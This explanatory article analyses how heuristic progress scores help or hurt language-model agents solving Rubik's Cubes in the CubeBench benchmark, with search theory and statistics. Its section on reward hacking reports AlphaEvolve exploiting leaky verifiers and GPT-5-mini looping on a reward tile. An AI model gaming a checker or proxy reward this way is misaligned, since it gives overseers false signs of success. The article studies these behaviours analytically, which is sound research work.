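# Heuristic rewards in symbolic search: when they guide a capable agent, when they mislead it, and how agents drop them

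## What is a heuristic reward, and how can a search use one?

A heuristic reward is a number that an agent receives after each move, based on a rough estimate of how close the new situation is to a solution. Such rewards are useful because many problems give no feedback until they are solved. For example, checking whether every face of a Rubik's Cube shows a single colour gives the same answer after every turn until the cube is solved. A count of the stickers already in their right places can change with each turn. Researchers use heuristic rewards to train programs and, more recently, to guide language models as they work on a single problem.

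### States, moves and the goal test

In their classic account of problem solving, the *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued that stating a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and that solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. Symbolic search is a form of problem solving in which exact rules govern every move. A state describes the whole situation, a move turns one state into another, and a goal test checks whether a given state is a solution.

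A state of the cube is the colour of each of its 54 stickers. *CubeBench* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language-model agents, allows twelve moves, which are quarter turns of any of the six faces in either direction. The goal test checks whether each face shows one colour. The depth of a cube is the smallest number of these moves that solves it.

A computer can apply the goal test in an instant, but the number of candidates makes the search difficult. Newell and Simon noted that if every state offers B moves, the tree of possibilities grows as B to the power of D, where D is the number of moves ahead. With 12 moves per state, there are 12 sequences of length one, 144 of length two and 1,728 of length three, or 1,884 in total.

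Many of those sequences lead to the same state. Of the 144 two-move sequences, 12 turn a face and turn it straight back, and others differ only in order (left face then right face, or right then left), so just 114 states lie exactly two moves away. Tomas Rokicki and Morley Davidson list such counts in *God's Number is 26 in the Quarter-Turn Metric*. Their counts add up to 1,195 distinct states within three moves, including the starting one. Even with duplicates removed, each further move multiplies the count by a little more than nine. About 77 million states lie exactly eight moves from a solved cube, and about 584 billion lie exactly twelve away. The cube has 43,252,003,274,489,856,000 states (roughly 4.3 × 10^19), and Rokicki and Davidson proved that every one can be solved in at most 26 quarter turns.

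### Blind search and guided search

Blind search uses only the moves and the goal test. Breadth-first search, the simplest kind, tries every one-move sequence, then every two-move sequence, and so on until one passes the goal test. It finds a shortest solution but has to try every shorter sequence first, which is manageable when the solution is three moves long but impractical when it is twelve.

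Guided search adds a heuristic, a quick-to-compute estimate of how close a state is to the goal. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the textbook definition, in which h(n) estimates the lowest path cost from n to a goal, so low values are good. A progress score, φ(s), instead rises as the state seems to get closer to the goal. Setting φ = −h converts one into the other.

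Greedy hill climbing is the simplest way to use such a number. The searcher looks at the states one move away, moves to one that scores better, and repeats. It needs almost no memory because it keeps no record of the alternatives. It stops when no neighbour scores better, which can happen on a plateau, where no nearby move changes the score, or at a local optimum, where every move makes it worse.

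A searcher can get some protection from lookahead, which means examining sequences of several moves before committing to one. With a lookahead of three, a cube program can accept a turn that lowers the score if a better state lies two turns beyond it. The program must then examine 1,884 sequences for each decision instead of 12.

Best-first search keeps a list of every state it has generated and always continues from the most promising one, wherever it is in the tree. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) explains that such a search eventually finds a solution if one exists, whatever the heuristic, provided that it eventually explores every state on its list. A bad estimate slows the search, possibly too much for it to finish in practice, whereas the same estimate can leave a hill climber permanently stuck.

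Turning a heuristic into a reward takes one subtraction. Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*, start from the difficulty that a program learning by trial and error gets no sign that one sequence is better than another until it first reaches the goal. They therefore pay it for reducing the estimated distance. CubeBench uses the plain form of the same idea. The reward for a move from state s to state s′ is

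R = φ(s′) − φ(s),

so a turn that puts three more stickers in place pays 3 and a turn that displaces three costs 3. This is a dense reward, one that arrives after every move. The reward for actually solving the cube is all or nothing.

The two projects calculate the reward in the same way but differ in what it does to the agent. Wei and colleagues distinguish training, where a reward makes lasting changes to a model's parameters, from search, where it guides a single attempt and leaves the parameters unchanged. Gehring and colleagues used the reward in training. The agents in CubeBench were searching, so no learning process pushed them toward higher scores. They received the reward as a number in their input and could use it however they chose.

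### How a language-model agent searches

A language-model agent can write any of these algorithms itself, so it does not have to follow a particular one. In each step of CubeBench, an agent reasons in text about what to do, writes and runs code that turns the cube, and reads the output. It gets at most 20 steps and 30 minutes, but the code in a single step can loop through thousands of turns.

GPT-5 made heavy use of this freedom. It wrote beam searches, which keep only a few of the best states at each level of the tree, and iterative-deepening searches, which explore to a fixed limit and start over with a larger one. On cubes of depth one to four, given the full state as text, it averaged 85,869 turns per cube. Gao and colleagues also ran a variant in which the agent had to submit a finished list of moves and could not put turns inside a program. GPT-5's success rate fell from 0.75 to 0.25,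 or from 15 of 20 cubes to five. Although the sample is small, the large drop indicates that much of GPT-5's skill at shallow cubes came from the searches it programmed.

Both a search program and the model running it can use a progress score. The command that turns the cube returns the reward, so a program can sort thousands of states by it without the model reading any of the values. The model can also read the values itself, judge whether they are useful, and change its plan. The program can't judge whether the score is useful unless someone codes a check for that.

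### Evidence, objective or goal test

A score's effect on a search depends on how the searcher uses it, and people tend to confuse three different uses.

A searcher can treat the score as evidence about where to look. Newell and Simon described chess programs this way. The programs cannot search all the way to checkmate, so they judge positions by "approximate, and often erroneous, measures" of whether a line of play leads to a win. Checkmate remains the test of winning. Other evidence can outweigh the score. If a long exploration of a high-scoring branch has led nowhere, the searcher can leave it, having lost only time.

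A searcher can also treat the score as the thing to maximise, which is sometimes right. AlphaEvolve is a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 67 mathematical problems and illustrates the approach with the search for a 50-vertex graph that has as many edges as possible but no triangles or four-cycles. For any graph that obeys the rules, the edge count is what the mathematician wants to maximise, so one more edge makes a better answer. With a Rubik's cube, however, only a full solution counts, so one more sticker in place is worth something only if it brings the solution nearer.

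Finally, the score can replace the goal test, so that a high enough number counts as success. This is risky because the checker may have flaws. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes "cheated" by exploiting loopholes in leaky verifiers. For example, a checker that tests an inequality at a thousand points will pass a function that violates it only between those points. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry, reports that an apparently perfect score could be an artifact of a weak test suite, and that most of the work went into revising the set-up until the scored objective matched the intended one.

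### Misguided search and reward hacking

These jobs matter because a bad score can spoil a search in two ways. The first is misguided search, in which the agent is still looking for the real solution but the score leads it in the wrong direction. The second is reward hacking, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines as behaviour that maximises a proxy reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. A proxy reward is any reward that stands in for the real goal and can differ from it.

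We can tell a misguided search from reward hacking by asking whether the agent would accept a sequence of moves that reaches the real goal but lowers the score along the way. An agent on a misguided search would accept it at once, since it was looking for a way to reach that goal, while an agent that is hacking its reward would have no reason to accept.

Real cases can be harder to classify. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models on a small grid called Boat Race, where arrow tiles give reward and the designers want the agent to drive laps. In one episode, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off an arrow tile repeatedly, doing little else from step 36, although it noted in its reasoning that it was oscillating. GPT-5-mini averaged only 9.43 in reward on this grid, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which drove the laps, averaged 24.07, so driving laps was also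 the better way to collect the proxy reward. The prompts had also left out what the task was. "Reward hacking" therefore describes the agent's behaviour more accurately than what it gained, and the loop was at least partly a failure to search well.

This confusion is less likely with the cube. The sticker count reaches its maximum of 54 only when the cube is solved, and the environment applies the goal test separately. So if a progress score makes a capable agent solve fewer cubes, the first explanation to consider is that the score misdirected its search.

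If the problem is misguided search, an investigator should examine how the score varies across the states near the agent, how far ahead the agent looks, and how much weight it gives the score. If the problem is reward hacking, the investigator should ask what the agent is actually pursuing and where the proxy can rise without progress toward the goal.

### When is a score well aligned with its goal?

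A search needs a score that guides it to the goal, which is different from a score that is accurate or highest at the goal. Pereira and colleagues work with a version of this property for the simplest searcher, a hill climber that sees one move ahead. They call a heuristic "direct" if every unsolved state that the climber can reach by strictly improving moves offers another strictly improving move, and none of those moves leads into a dead end, a state from which the goal is out of reach. A hill climber with a direct heuristic always reaches a goal. Each step improves the score, so the climber never visits a state twice. Since the number of states is finite, the climb must end, and it can end only at a goal.

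This property applies only to states that the climber visits. It also doesn't require correct distances, so a direct heuristic stays direct if all its values are doubled. *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* (2023) argues that training a heuristic should aim to put states in the right order, which is easier to learn than the distance itself, and that even a perfect distance estimate does not guarantee the most efficient search.

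Most searchers can look more than one move ahead, and the definition should account for this. Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, describe enforced hill-climbing, which runs a breadth-first search from the current state until it finds a state with a better value, moves there, and repeats. They prove that the method always finds a solution when the problem has no dead ends. The cube has none, because every turn can be undone.

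On a cube, then, enforced hill-climbing works with any score that is highest only at the solved state. But if the score is 1 for a solved cube and 0 for every other state, the method is just blind search. A score is useful when it lets the search find the next improvement quickly.

A score is well aligned for a given searcher and starting state if, at every unsolved state the score leads to, the searcher can look far enough ahead to find a better-scoring state from which the goal is still reachable. Alignment therefore depends on both the score and the searcher. A score that leads a program to the goal when it checks six moves ahead may leave it stuck when it checks only two.

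How far ahead an agent can search depends partly on how many turns it can make. A simple program that tries every sequence of up to four quarter turns, undoing each turn as it backs out, makes 45,240 turns. Trying every sequence of up to five takes 542,904. GPT-5 averaged about 86,000 turns per cube, so without clever pruning it could search all sequences of up to about four moves from one state, once. Even a sensible-looking score would be of little use to it if the next improvement were regularly six or seven moves away.

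Well-aligned scores are also hard to design. Pereira and colleagues point out that constructing a direct heuristic for a given task is as hard as solving the task. A score chosen because it seems to track progress, such as a count of correct stickers, does not guarantee that the next improvement is close by.

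## Did progress scores help or hurt language-model agents on the Rubik's Cube?

Gao and colleagues tested three scores that seem to track progress on the cube. When GPT-5 could read the whole cube as text, it solved fewer cubes with two of the scores than with none, but when it had only pictures, it solved more with all three. The losses are small enough to be due to chance, but the largest gain probably isn't.

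### How the experiment worked

Gao and colleagues released CubeBench in December 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The agent has 20 steps and 30 minutes for each cube. It writes Python code that can call a few commands, including one that turns a face and one that returns the current view of the cube.

The agent sees the cube in one of four ways. In the text view it gets a string of 54 letters, one for each sticker's colour. In the unfolded view it gets an image of all six faces laid flat. The face view is an image of a single face, and the corner view is an image of the three faces that meet at one corner, drawn in perspective. With the face and corner views, the agent has to move its viewpoint to see the rest of the cube.

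The short tasks use cubes of depth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the long tasks use depths 8, 12, 16 and 20. Each depth has five cubes, so every success rate comes from 20 cubes, and each cube changes the rate by 0.05. The same cubes appear in all four views.

The three progress scores are:

- **Solved faces:** the number of faces on which all nine stickers are correct.
- **Correct stickers:** the number of stickers in their home positions.
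- **Layer stage:** the last stage completed in the layer-by-layer method that beginners learn, from 0 to 7. The stages are the bottom cross, the bottom corners, the middle-layer edges, the top cross, the positions of the top edges, the positions of the top corners, and finally the orientation of the top corners. Gao and colleagues call this the heuristic score.

Each run used one score or none. The reward for each turn was the change in the score, or zero in runs without a score.

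### When the agent could read the cube as text

These are the success rates on the short tasks in the text view:

| Model | No score | Solved faces | Correct stickers | Layer stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Gao and colleagues suggest that an outside reward can conflict with the strategy a capable agent develops for itself. They cite a run in which GPT-5 made no progress with the layer score until it dropped the score and pursued a subgoal of its own. They also suggest that a weaker agent with no strong strategy often benefits from any guidance, and cite a run by Claude Sonnet 4 as an example.

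Claude had a cube of depth 2 and the sticker score. It turned the left face, got a reward of +10 and kept the turn. It then tried the top face, got −12 and turned it back. Turning the bottom face got +12, so Claude kept that turn too. This is hill climbing, and it seems to have worked. The bottom turn probably solved the cube, because the rewards for the two kept turns add up to 22, and two quarter turns on adjacent faces of a solved cube put exactly 22 stickers out of place. Gao and colleagues describe the run only as incremental progress.

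The run shows that a score can guide a weak agent, but the table is limited evidence that scores generally help weak agents and hurt strong ones. GPT-5 solved 15 cubes with no score and 10 with the layer score. If the score made no difference, a gap at least that large would have a probability of about 0.19, according to a rough check using a two-sided Fisher's exact test on the published rates. The drop from 15 cubes to 13 with the sticker score could easily be chance.

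The evidence that scores helped Claude is no stronger. Its largest gain, from one cube to five with the sticker score, gives a probability of about 0.18 by the same calculation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also weak, solving two cubes without a score and no more than two with any of the three scores. So the claim that weaker agents benefit from scores is based on only one of the two weak models.

GPT-5 also solved two more cubes with the face score than with no score. That gain could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that outside rewards generally hinder a strong agent. If there is a conflict, it depends on the score. The widest gap in GPT-5's results is between two scores, with 17 cubes solved using the face score and 10 using the layer score. The probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance is about 0.04, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the gap is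 the largest of six possible comparisons.

Fisher's test treats the runs with and without a score as unrelated samples, although the benchmark has one fixed set of cubes. Results for each cube would be better, because they would show whether GPT-5 failed on five cubes that it had solved without the score, or failed on eight and solved three others. Even those results might not settle whether the score hurt. With these totals, the strongest evidence of harm would be five cubes going from solved to unsolved and none going the other way. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, a split that lopsided would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)^5, or about 0.06.

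Repeated runs would help more. Gao and colleagues ran the leading models three times on each cube when they charted success by depth, but those runs didn't include progress scores. They also reached GPT-5 through an intermediary service, OpenRouter, without specifying its reasoning effort, which could have added some variation.

### What could a score add in the text view?

In the text view, the agent can calculate all three scores itself. Claude did this during the run above with a line of code that counted the matches between the current string and the solved one.

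GPT-5 came up with a similar measure when it had no score at all. In one run, it scrambled the cube repeatedly and compared the stickers before and after each turn, until it knew where every turn sends every sticker. It then simulated the cube inside its own program, ranked the states by the number of wrong stickers, and kept the best 1,500 at each level. The program found a four-move solution. (Gao and colleagues list this cube as depth 8. A cube with a four-move solution can't be that deep, so the label is probably a mistake, and the run does not contradict their finding that no agent solved a long task.)

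So in the text view a progress score gives a capable agent no new information about the cube, but it can still change what the agent does. The agent receives the reward only when it turns the real cube, not when its program simulates turns in memory. To use the reward, it has to search with real turns or work out how the score is calculated and code that into its simulation.

This may be part of how the layer score hurt GPT-5, if it did. This is uncertain because GPT-5 averaged about 86,000 real turns per short cube even without a score, so it often searched that way already. Turn counts from the runs with scores would show whether it searched less systematically in them, but Gao and colleagues report only success rates for those runs.

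GPT-5's success rate fell from 0.75 to 0.25 in the no-code variant, which gives an idea of how much it could lose by not using code. The probability of a gap that large by chance is about 0.004, again calculated from the published rates, so this result is much more certain than the effect of any score in the text view. GPT-5's average number of turns per move in the shortest solution fell from about 27,000 to about 73.

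Other models that relied on large searches also solved fewer cubes. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b fell from four solved cubes to none, and Kimi K2 fell from three to none. Grok-4, which made fewer than four turns per cube even with code, rose from four to six. Since GPT-5 depended heavily on programmed search, anything that made its searches less systematic could have led it to solve several fewer cubes. The variant had no progress scores, so it doesn't show whether a score helps a model that has to plan without code.

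Progress scores also could not help much on these cubes because none was more than four moves from solved, about as far as GPT-5 could search exhaustively. When GPT-5 had a correct program and could see the cube's state, searching without a score was nearly enough.

### When the agent had only pictures

GPT-5's results on the same short cubes look quite different in the three picture views:

| View | No score | Solved faces | Correct stickers | Layer stage |
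|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfolded | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Face | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Corner | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Every score raised the success rate in every picture view. The clearest case is the corner view with the sticker score, where GPT-5 went from one solved cube to ten (Fisher's test, p of about 0.003). This gain is still significant if the 0.05 threshold is divided by 12, to about 0.004, to account for GPT-5's twelve comparisons between a score and no score across the four views.

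The other gains are weaker evidence individually. In the unfolded view, the rise from four cubes to eleven has a p-value just under 0.05. In the face view, even the largest gain, from eight cubes to thirteen, has a p-value of about 0.2. The overall pattern is convincing because all nine changes are improvements. Across the three picture views, GPT-5 solved 13 of 60 without a score, 29 with the face score, 32 with the sticker score and 28 with the layer score. These are the same 20 cubes shown in three views, so they are weaker evidence than 60 separate cubes would be.

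The layer score gives the clearest comparison. With it, GPT-5 solved five fewer cubes in the text view and five more in each of the three picture views. A rough test of whether the score's effect differs between the text view and the face view gives a p-value of about 0.02, and the same test gives smaller p-values for the other two picture views. The evidence that the score's usefulness depends on the view is stronger than the evidence that it hurts in the text view.

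A recorded run suggests why. GPT-5 had a cube of depth 3, the corner view and the layer score, and it wrote a program that tried all 12 single turns and looked for the one with the largest positive reward. If none raised the score, the program tried every pair of turns, and then every sequence of three. It applied the best sequence it found and started again. One full round takes about 4,100 turns, including those needed to undo each trial, which is easy for a program.

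In the first round, a turn of the bottom face followed by one of the back face raised the score by 4. Reversing the bottom-face turn then raised it by another 2. The program found no further improvement within three turns and stopped. The search did not use the picture of the cube, which GPT-5 displayed only after the program stopped. Gao and colleagues do not say whether the cube was solved. A solved cube scores 7, so a total gain of 6 would mean it was solved only if it started at stage 1.

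GPT-5 had turned a visual problem into a search problem. Its program used the reward to choose which sequences to keep, so GPT-5 didn't need to know where any sticker was. Gao and colleagues treat this as a way of bypassing visual reasoning, which matters for a benchmark meant to measure that ability. But for an agent trying to solve cubes, it was a sensible use of the available information.

Another experiment in CubeBench supports this explanation. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5 a program that can solve any cube from a correct description. In the text view, GPT-5 then solved 19 or 20 of the 20 short cubes, depending on whether it had to convert the description into the solver's format itself. In the corner view it solved none, because it couldn't turn the pictures into a correct description. With the sticker score instead of the solver, it solved ten in the same view.

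The scores may also have helped programs recognise a solved cube, since a sudden rise in the score can serve as a rough signal that the cube is solved or nearly so. In the text view, a program can check this from the string, but in a picture view it would first have to decode the image. Without a score, GPT-5 made far fewer turns in the picture views, averaging 387 per cube in the unfolded view, 162 in the face view and 8,773 in the corner view. One likely reason is that its programs had no easy way to recognise success.

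CubeBench can't separate these two benefits without further runs in which the command returns only whether the cube is solved. If GPT-5 did almost as well in those runs, most of the gain would have come from having a goal test that its code could read, and little from the guidance.

An agent also needs some skill to benefit from a score. Claude Sonnet 4 solved none of the 60 short picture tasks without a score and three or four with one. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two without a score and never more than two with one. Both had no more information than GPT-5, yet they gained little or nothing from the score. Scores helped substantially only when the agent couldn't read the cube reliably but could write a good search program.

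### Why no score helped on the long tasks

Every model failed every long task in every view, with or without a score. Zero successes out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14 per cent, but a substantial benefit from the scores is unlikely because the result was the same in so many conditions.

Gao and colleagues attribute the failures to a basic weakness in tracking the cube over long sequences. For GPT-5 in the text view, the size of the search seems a simpler explanation. Its programs could read the exact state after every turn, so they didn't have to track it unaided. Without a progress score, GPT-5 averaged about 438,000 turns per long cube, roughly five times its average on short ones, but about 77 million states are exactly eight moves from a solved cube. With the solver program, GPT-5 solved 19 or 20 of the 20 long cubes in the text view.

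For example, in one failed run on a cube of depth 12, GPT-5 searched forward from the scrambled state and backward from the solved one, looking for a state where the two searches would meet. This is a good method, because two shallow searches take much less computation than one deep search. But GPT-5 limited the backward search to five moves and the forward search to six. Together they could cover only eleven moves, so they could not have met even if the Python interpreter had not stopped the program first.

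A progress score could in principle make such searches manageable by ruling out most of the branches, but none of the three did so at depth 8 or beyond. CubeBench skips depths 5, 6 and 7, which would be useful to test because exhaustive search becomes impractical for GPT-5 in that range while the solution is still fairly close. A good score could help more there than on the short tasks, and a bad one might do more damage.

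### Can models judge a move without a score?

A progress score is most useful to an agent that can't tell good moves from bad ones. *Cube Bench* (Anand and Shareghi, 2025), a separate study from CubeBench, tested this ability by showing a model the state of the cube and one possible move, then asking whether the move would reduce, increase or not change the distance to the solution. It counted a half turn as one move, so its depths are not quite the same as those in CubeBench.

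A correct answer to the question gives the sign of the reward that a perfect progress score would return. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 79 per cent of the time at depth 1, 65 per cent at depth 2 and 62 per cent at depth 3. The six open-weight models scored between 27 and 41 per cent, and guessing among the three answers would score about 33. After a correction for chance agreement, Gemini was clearly better than guessing at every depth, and the other six were close to guessing. Some were strongly biased. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, for example, mostly answered that a move would make things worse, so it missed many moves that helped.

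GLM-4.5V, one of the open-weight models, copied all nine stickers of the front face correctly in 96 per cent of trials at depth 3, but judged moves no better than chance. So although a score adds no information in the text view, it could still help an agent that has everything it needs to calculate how promising a state is but fails to do so. That would fit Claude's modest gains with the full text.

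Anand and Shareghi also asked models to choose a series of moves, picking each from four options and applying it to the cube before the next choice. They ended an attempt at the first move that was not among the best available. Gemini's share of correct steps fell from 90 per cent at depth 1 to 10 per cent on deeper cubes. Every step after a mistake also counted as wrong, so its choices worsened less quickly than this fall suggests.

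In a further test at depth 3, models had six more moves to solve the cube after their first mistake. Gemini succeeded 40 per cent of the time, although the sample was so small that the plausible range runs from 12 to 77 per cent. No other model did better than 8 per cent. An outside score might help an agent recover from a wrong move, since a negative reward shows at once that the turn lowered the score. How reliably that drop indicates a mistake depends on how well the score tracks the distance to the solution.

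Across the seven models, skill at judging moves had a correlation of 0.997 with skill at choosing them at depth 1. Six of the models were close to chance, so the correlation mostly reflects the gap between Gemini and the other models.

The two studies can be compared only loosely. Gemini was the only model in Cube Bench that could judge moves, and it gained nothing from the scores in CubeBench, as we would expect if scores mainly replace judgement that the agent lacks. But Gemini solved so few cubes in CubeBench that its results can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Cube Bench did not include GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, the two models whose results changed most with scores in CubeBench. CubeBench did not include the exact distance to the solution among its scores. Runs with that score would have shown how much a perfect score helps, and so how much of the trouble comes from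 the scores themselves.

### Results from newer models

The models in the CubeBench reward experiments date from 2025. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models on the cube, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. All six models solved the three easiest levels, failures began at the fourth, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the sixth. But they list the scrambling sequence as the input to the task, and a model that sees the scramble can solve the cube without searching, by undoing the moves in reverse order.

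Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the smaller 2×2 cube in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31 per cent of cubes after one scrambling turn, 28 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. A neural network with only about 10,000 parameters, trained by trial and error on the same puzzle, solved 100, 96 and 91 per cent. Gao and colleagues also trained a small network, which matched GPT-5's 0.75 on the short cubes while making about five turns per cube. Shallow cubes are easy for a program that has practised on them, so the low scores of much larger models reflect their lack of practice more than the puzzle's difficulty.

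Neither of the 2026 studies compares runs with and without a progress score, so neither shows whether newer models gain or lose from one. The most informative test would use a model that reads pictures of the cube reliably. If GPT-5 gained from the scores because it couldn't see the cube's state, such a model should gain much less from them in the picture views.

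## Why can a score that peaks at the goal fail to lead there?

A score that peaks at the goal can still fail to guide a search a few moves away, because the searcher needs the score to rise with each move toward the goal. All three CubeBench scores reach their maximum only on a solved cube, yet on some cubes two to four turns from solved, each score goes flat or favors moves away from the solution.

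### The three scores near a solved cube

The scores in this table follow from Gao and colleagues' definitions. Each turn is a clockwise quarter turn unless marked reversed, and the layer method starts from the bottom face.

| Turns made from a solved cube | Depth | Correct stickers | Solved faces | Layer stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54 | 6 | 7 |
| Top | 1 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Front | 1 | 42 | 2 | 0 |
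| Front, front | 2 | 42 | 2 | 0 |
| Front, top | 2 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Front, top, front reversed | 3 | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| Front, top, front reversed, top reversed | 4 | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Front, front, back, back | 4 | 30 | 2 | 0 |

A quarter turn of one face of a solved cube moves 12 stickers onto faces of another colour, leaving 42 of the 54 correct. A quarter turn of an adjacent face then leaves 32 correct. Undoing the second turn and then the first raises the count by 10 and then 12, as in Claude Sonnet 4's run. Between those two gains, Claude lost 12 by turning the top face. That loss is also consistent with a cube one bottom turn from solved, because turning the opposite face displaces 12 more stickers.

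The sticker score is less helpful after a half turn. Turning the front face twice leaves the same 12 stickers wrong as turning it once, so the first correct turn back doesn't change the score and the second raises it by 12. From the half-turn position, none of the 12 possible turns raises the score, so a climber that accepts only improvements stops two turns from the goal.

At depth 3, the only turn that raises the score can lead away from the goal. Suppose someone turns the front face, then the top face, and then turns the front face back. The cube now has 38 correct stickers, and the three-turn solution starts by turning the front face again, which loses six. Of the twelve possible turns, only turning the top face back raises the score. It gains four stickers but leaves the cube four turns from solved, and every turn from there loses between 3 and 11 stickers. A hill climber therefore gets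 stuck at that point, with as many correct stickers as a cube one turn from solved. By symmetry, at least 48 of the 1,068 cubes at depth 3 get a climber stuck in the same way.

The face score is coarser. Every cube one turn from solved has two solved faces, but 96 of the 114 cubes at depth 2 have none. From most cubes at depth 4, a searcher following a shortest solution would see no change in the score until only one turn remained. A program that searches exhaustively can still use the score to recognise one turn early that a cube is close to solved. For a cube at depth 4, it can try the 1,884 sequences of up to three turns instead of the 22,620 of up to four.

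The layer score is least informative near the goal. The score is the last completed stage, and a stage should count only when all the earlier ones are also complete. Otherwise, a cube with only its bottom face turned would score 7, the same as a solved cube, because its top layer is finished.

The first step is a cross on the bottom face whose four edge pieces also match the sides. Turning any face except the top breaks it, so ten of the twelve cubes one turn from solved score 0. Of the 1,194 unsolved cubes within three turns of the goal, only 19 score more than 0.

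The rewards in one recorded run do not quite fit this definition. In the corner-view run described earlier, GPT-5's program earned 4 for a bottom turn and a back turn, then 2 for reversing the bottom turn. The cube was at depth 3, so those three turns may have solved it. If so, the cube was one bottom turn from solved before the last turn. That position scores 4 if the scoring program starts its layers from the top face, which matches the first reward, but the last turn should then have earned 3, not 2. The scoring program may differ from the published definition by a point. The guide to the code that Gao and colleagues released lists the score as an option but does not give its formula. Despite this discrepancy, the score's main weakness remains that it falls to 0 whenever the first cross breaks.

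### Plateaus, local optima and exit distance

*Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2011) precisely defines the places where a search stalls. A plateau is a connected region of states with the same score. An exit is a state with that score that has a better-scoring neighbour. The exit distance of a state is the number of moves to the nearest exit, including any that temporarily worsen the score.

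Some plateaus are easier to leave than others. On a bench, the searcher can reach an exit without the score getting worse. At a local optimum, it can't. (Hoffmann calls this a local minimum, because low values are good in planning.)

Under the sticker score, the half-turned cube is on a bench of only three cubes, those with the front face turned once, twice or three times. The first and last are exits, so the half-turned cube has an exit distance of 1. Both of its neutral turns lead to an exit, so a climber that accepts neutral moves escapes at once.

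The face score has a larger bench, a plateau where at least one state is a single turn from a better score. Turning only the front and back faces produces 15 unsolved cubes, all with exactly two solved faces. If both faces have made a half turn, the nearest cube that is one turn from a better score is three quarter turns away, so the score improves only on the fourth. A program that looks three quarter turns ahead would find no better score from there.

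The trap at depth 4 is a local optimum of the sticker score. Along the four-turn solution, the score goes from 42 to 38, 32, 42 and finally 54. A searcher taking that route has to accept two drops in a row, and its score doesn't rise above where it started until the cube is solved.

The layer score creates a more serious problem, because no single turn can raise it from 1, 2 or 3. Once the bottom cross is complete, only turns of the top face preserve it, and those turns can't place bottom corners or middle edges or change which top edges show the top colour. By Hoffmann's definition, those levels therefore have no exits, and a searcher can reach a higher score only by going through 0.

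For example, a cube scrambled by turning the front, top and right faces scores 0. A program that looks two turns ahead finds that reversing the right face and then the front face completes the bottom cross, so it makes those turns for a reward of 1. The cube is still three turns from solved, and no sequence of one or two turns improves the score further. If the program looked three turns ahead, it would find the solution.

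Exit distance matters because it determines how much searching is needed to find the next improvement. Enforced hill-climbing, which the first section described, runs a breadth-first search whenever it gets stuck, so its work grows exponentially with the exit distance but not with the length of the whole solution. If improvements are never more than three moves apart, even a long solution can be found through a series of small searches. On the cube, one round of the three-turn search that GPT-5 wrote for the corner view takes about 4,100 turns. Extending it to six turns would take about 7.1 million, far more than the 86,000 that GPT-5 averaged on the short tasks in the text view.

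Hoffmann studied how often improvements stay close together in 30 standard planning domains, which are families of problems such as delivering parcels or stacking blocks. The heuristic was the length of the shortest solution to a simplified version of each problem, in which actions never undo anything. For instance, a truck that drives from one town to another counts as being in both.

In 17 of the 30 domains, the heuristic recognised any dead ends, and the exit distance from local optima stayed below a fixed limit however large the problem became. Thirteen of those 17 had no local optima. In 12 of the 17, the exit distance from benches also had a fixed limit, so enforced hill-climbing with this heuristic takes only polynomial time.

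Hoffmann had earlier measured other features of these landscapes, including the size and diameter of local optima, and found that only the largest exit distances showed interesting patterns across many domains. So for someone designing a score, the size of a flat region may matter less than how far the searcher is from its edge.

These results apply to an idealised heuristic that is hard to compute, although Hoffmann reports that a practical approximation keeps most of its good properties in many domains. They also come from a particular set of domains, such as parcel delivery, where delivering one more parcel rarely requires taking back the ones already delivered. On a cube, almost every turn disturbs something that was already in place. The cube has no dead ends, so the difficulty lies entirely in how many moves it takes to reach a position with a better score.

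### Why the order of states matters more than accurate distances

A score can also fail by sending the search to the wrong state first. Suppose state A is two moves from the goal and state B is six. If a heuristic estimates these distances as 20 and 60, both estimates are ten times too large, but a greedy search still chooses A. With estimates of 5 and 4, which are much closer to the truth, the search chooses B.

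*Effective Heuristics for Suboptimal Best-First Search* (Wilt and Ruml, 2016) shows how large this effect can be. It compares greedy best-first search, which always continues from the state with the lowest estimate of moves remaining, with A*, which adds the number of moves already made to that estimate. One of the test problems was the Towers of Hanoi with 12 discs and four pegs.

One heuristic considered only the eight largest discs, and the other added an estimate for the four smallest. The fuller heuristic is never less accurate, and with it A* examined about 2.2 million states on average instead of 4.6 million. But greedy search got much worse, examining 36,023 states instead of 771.

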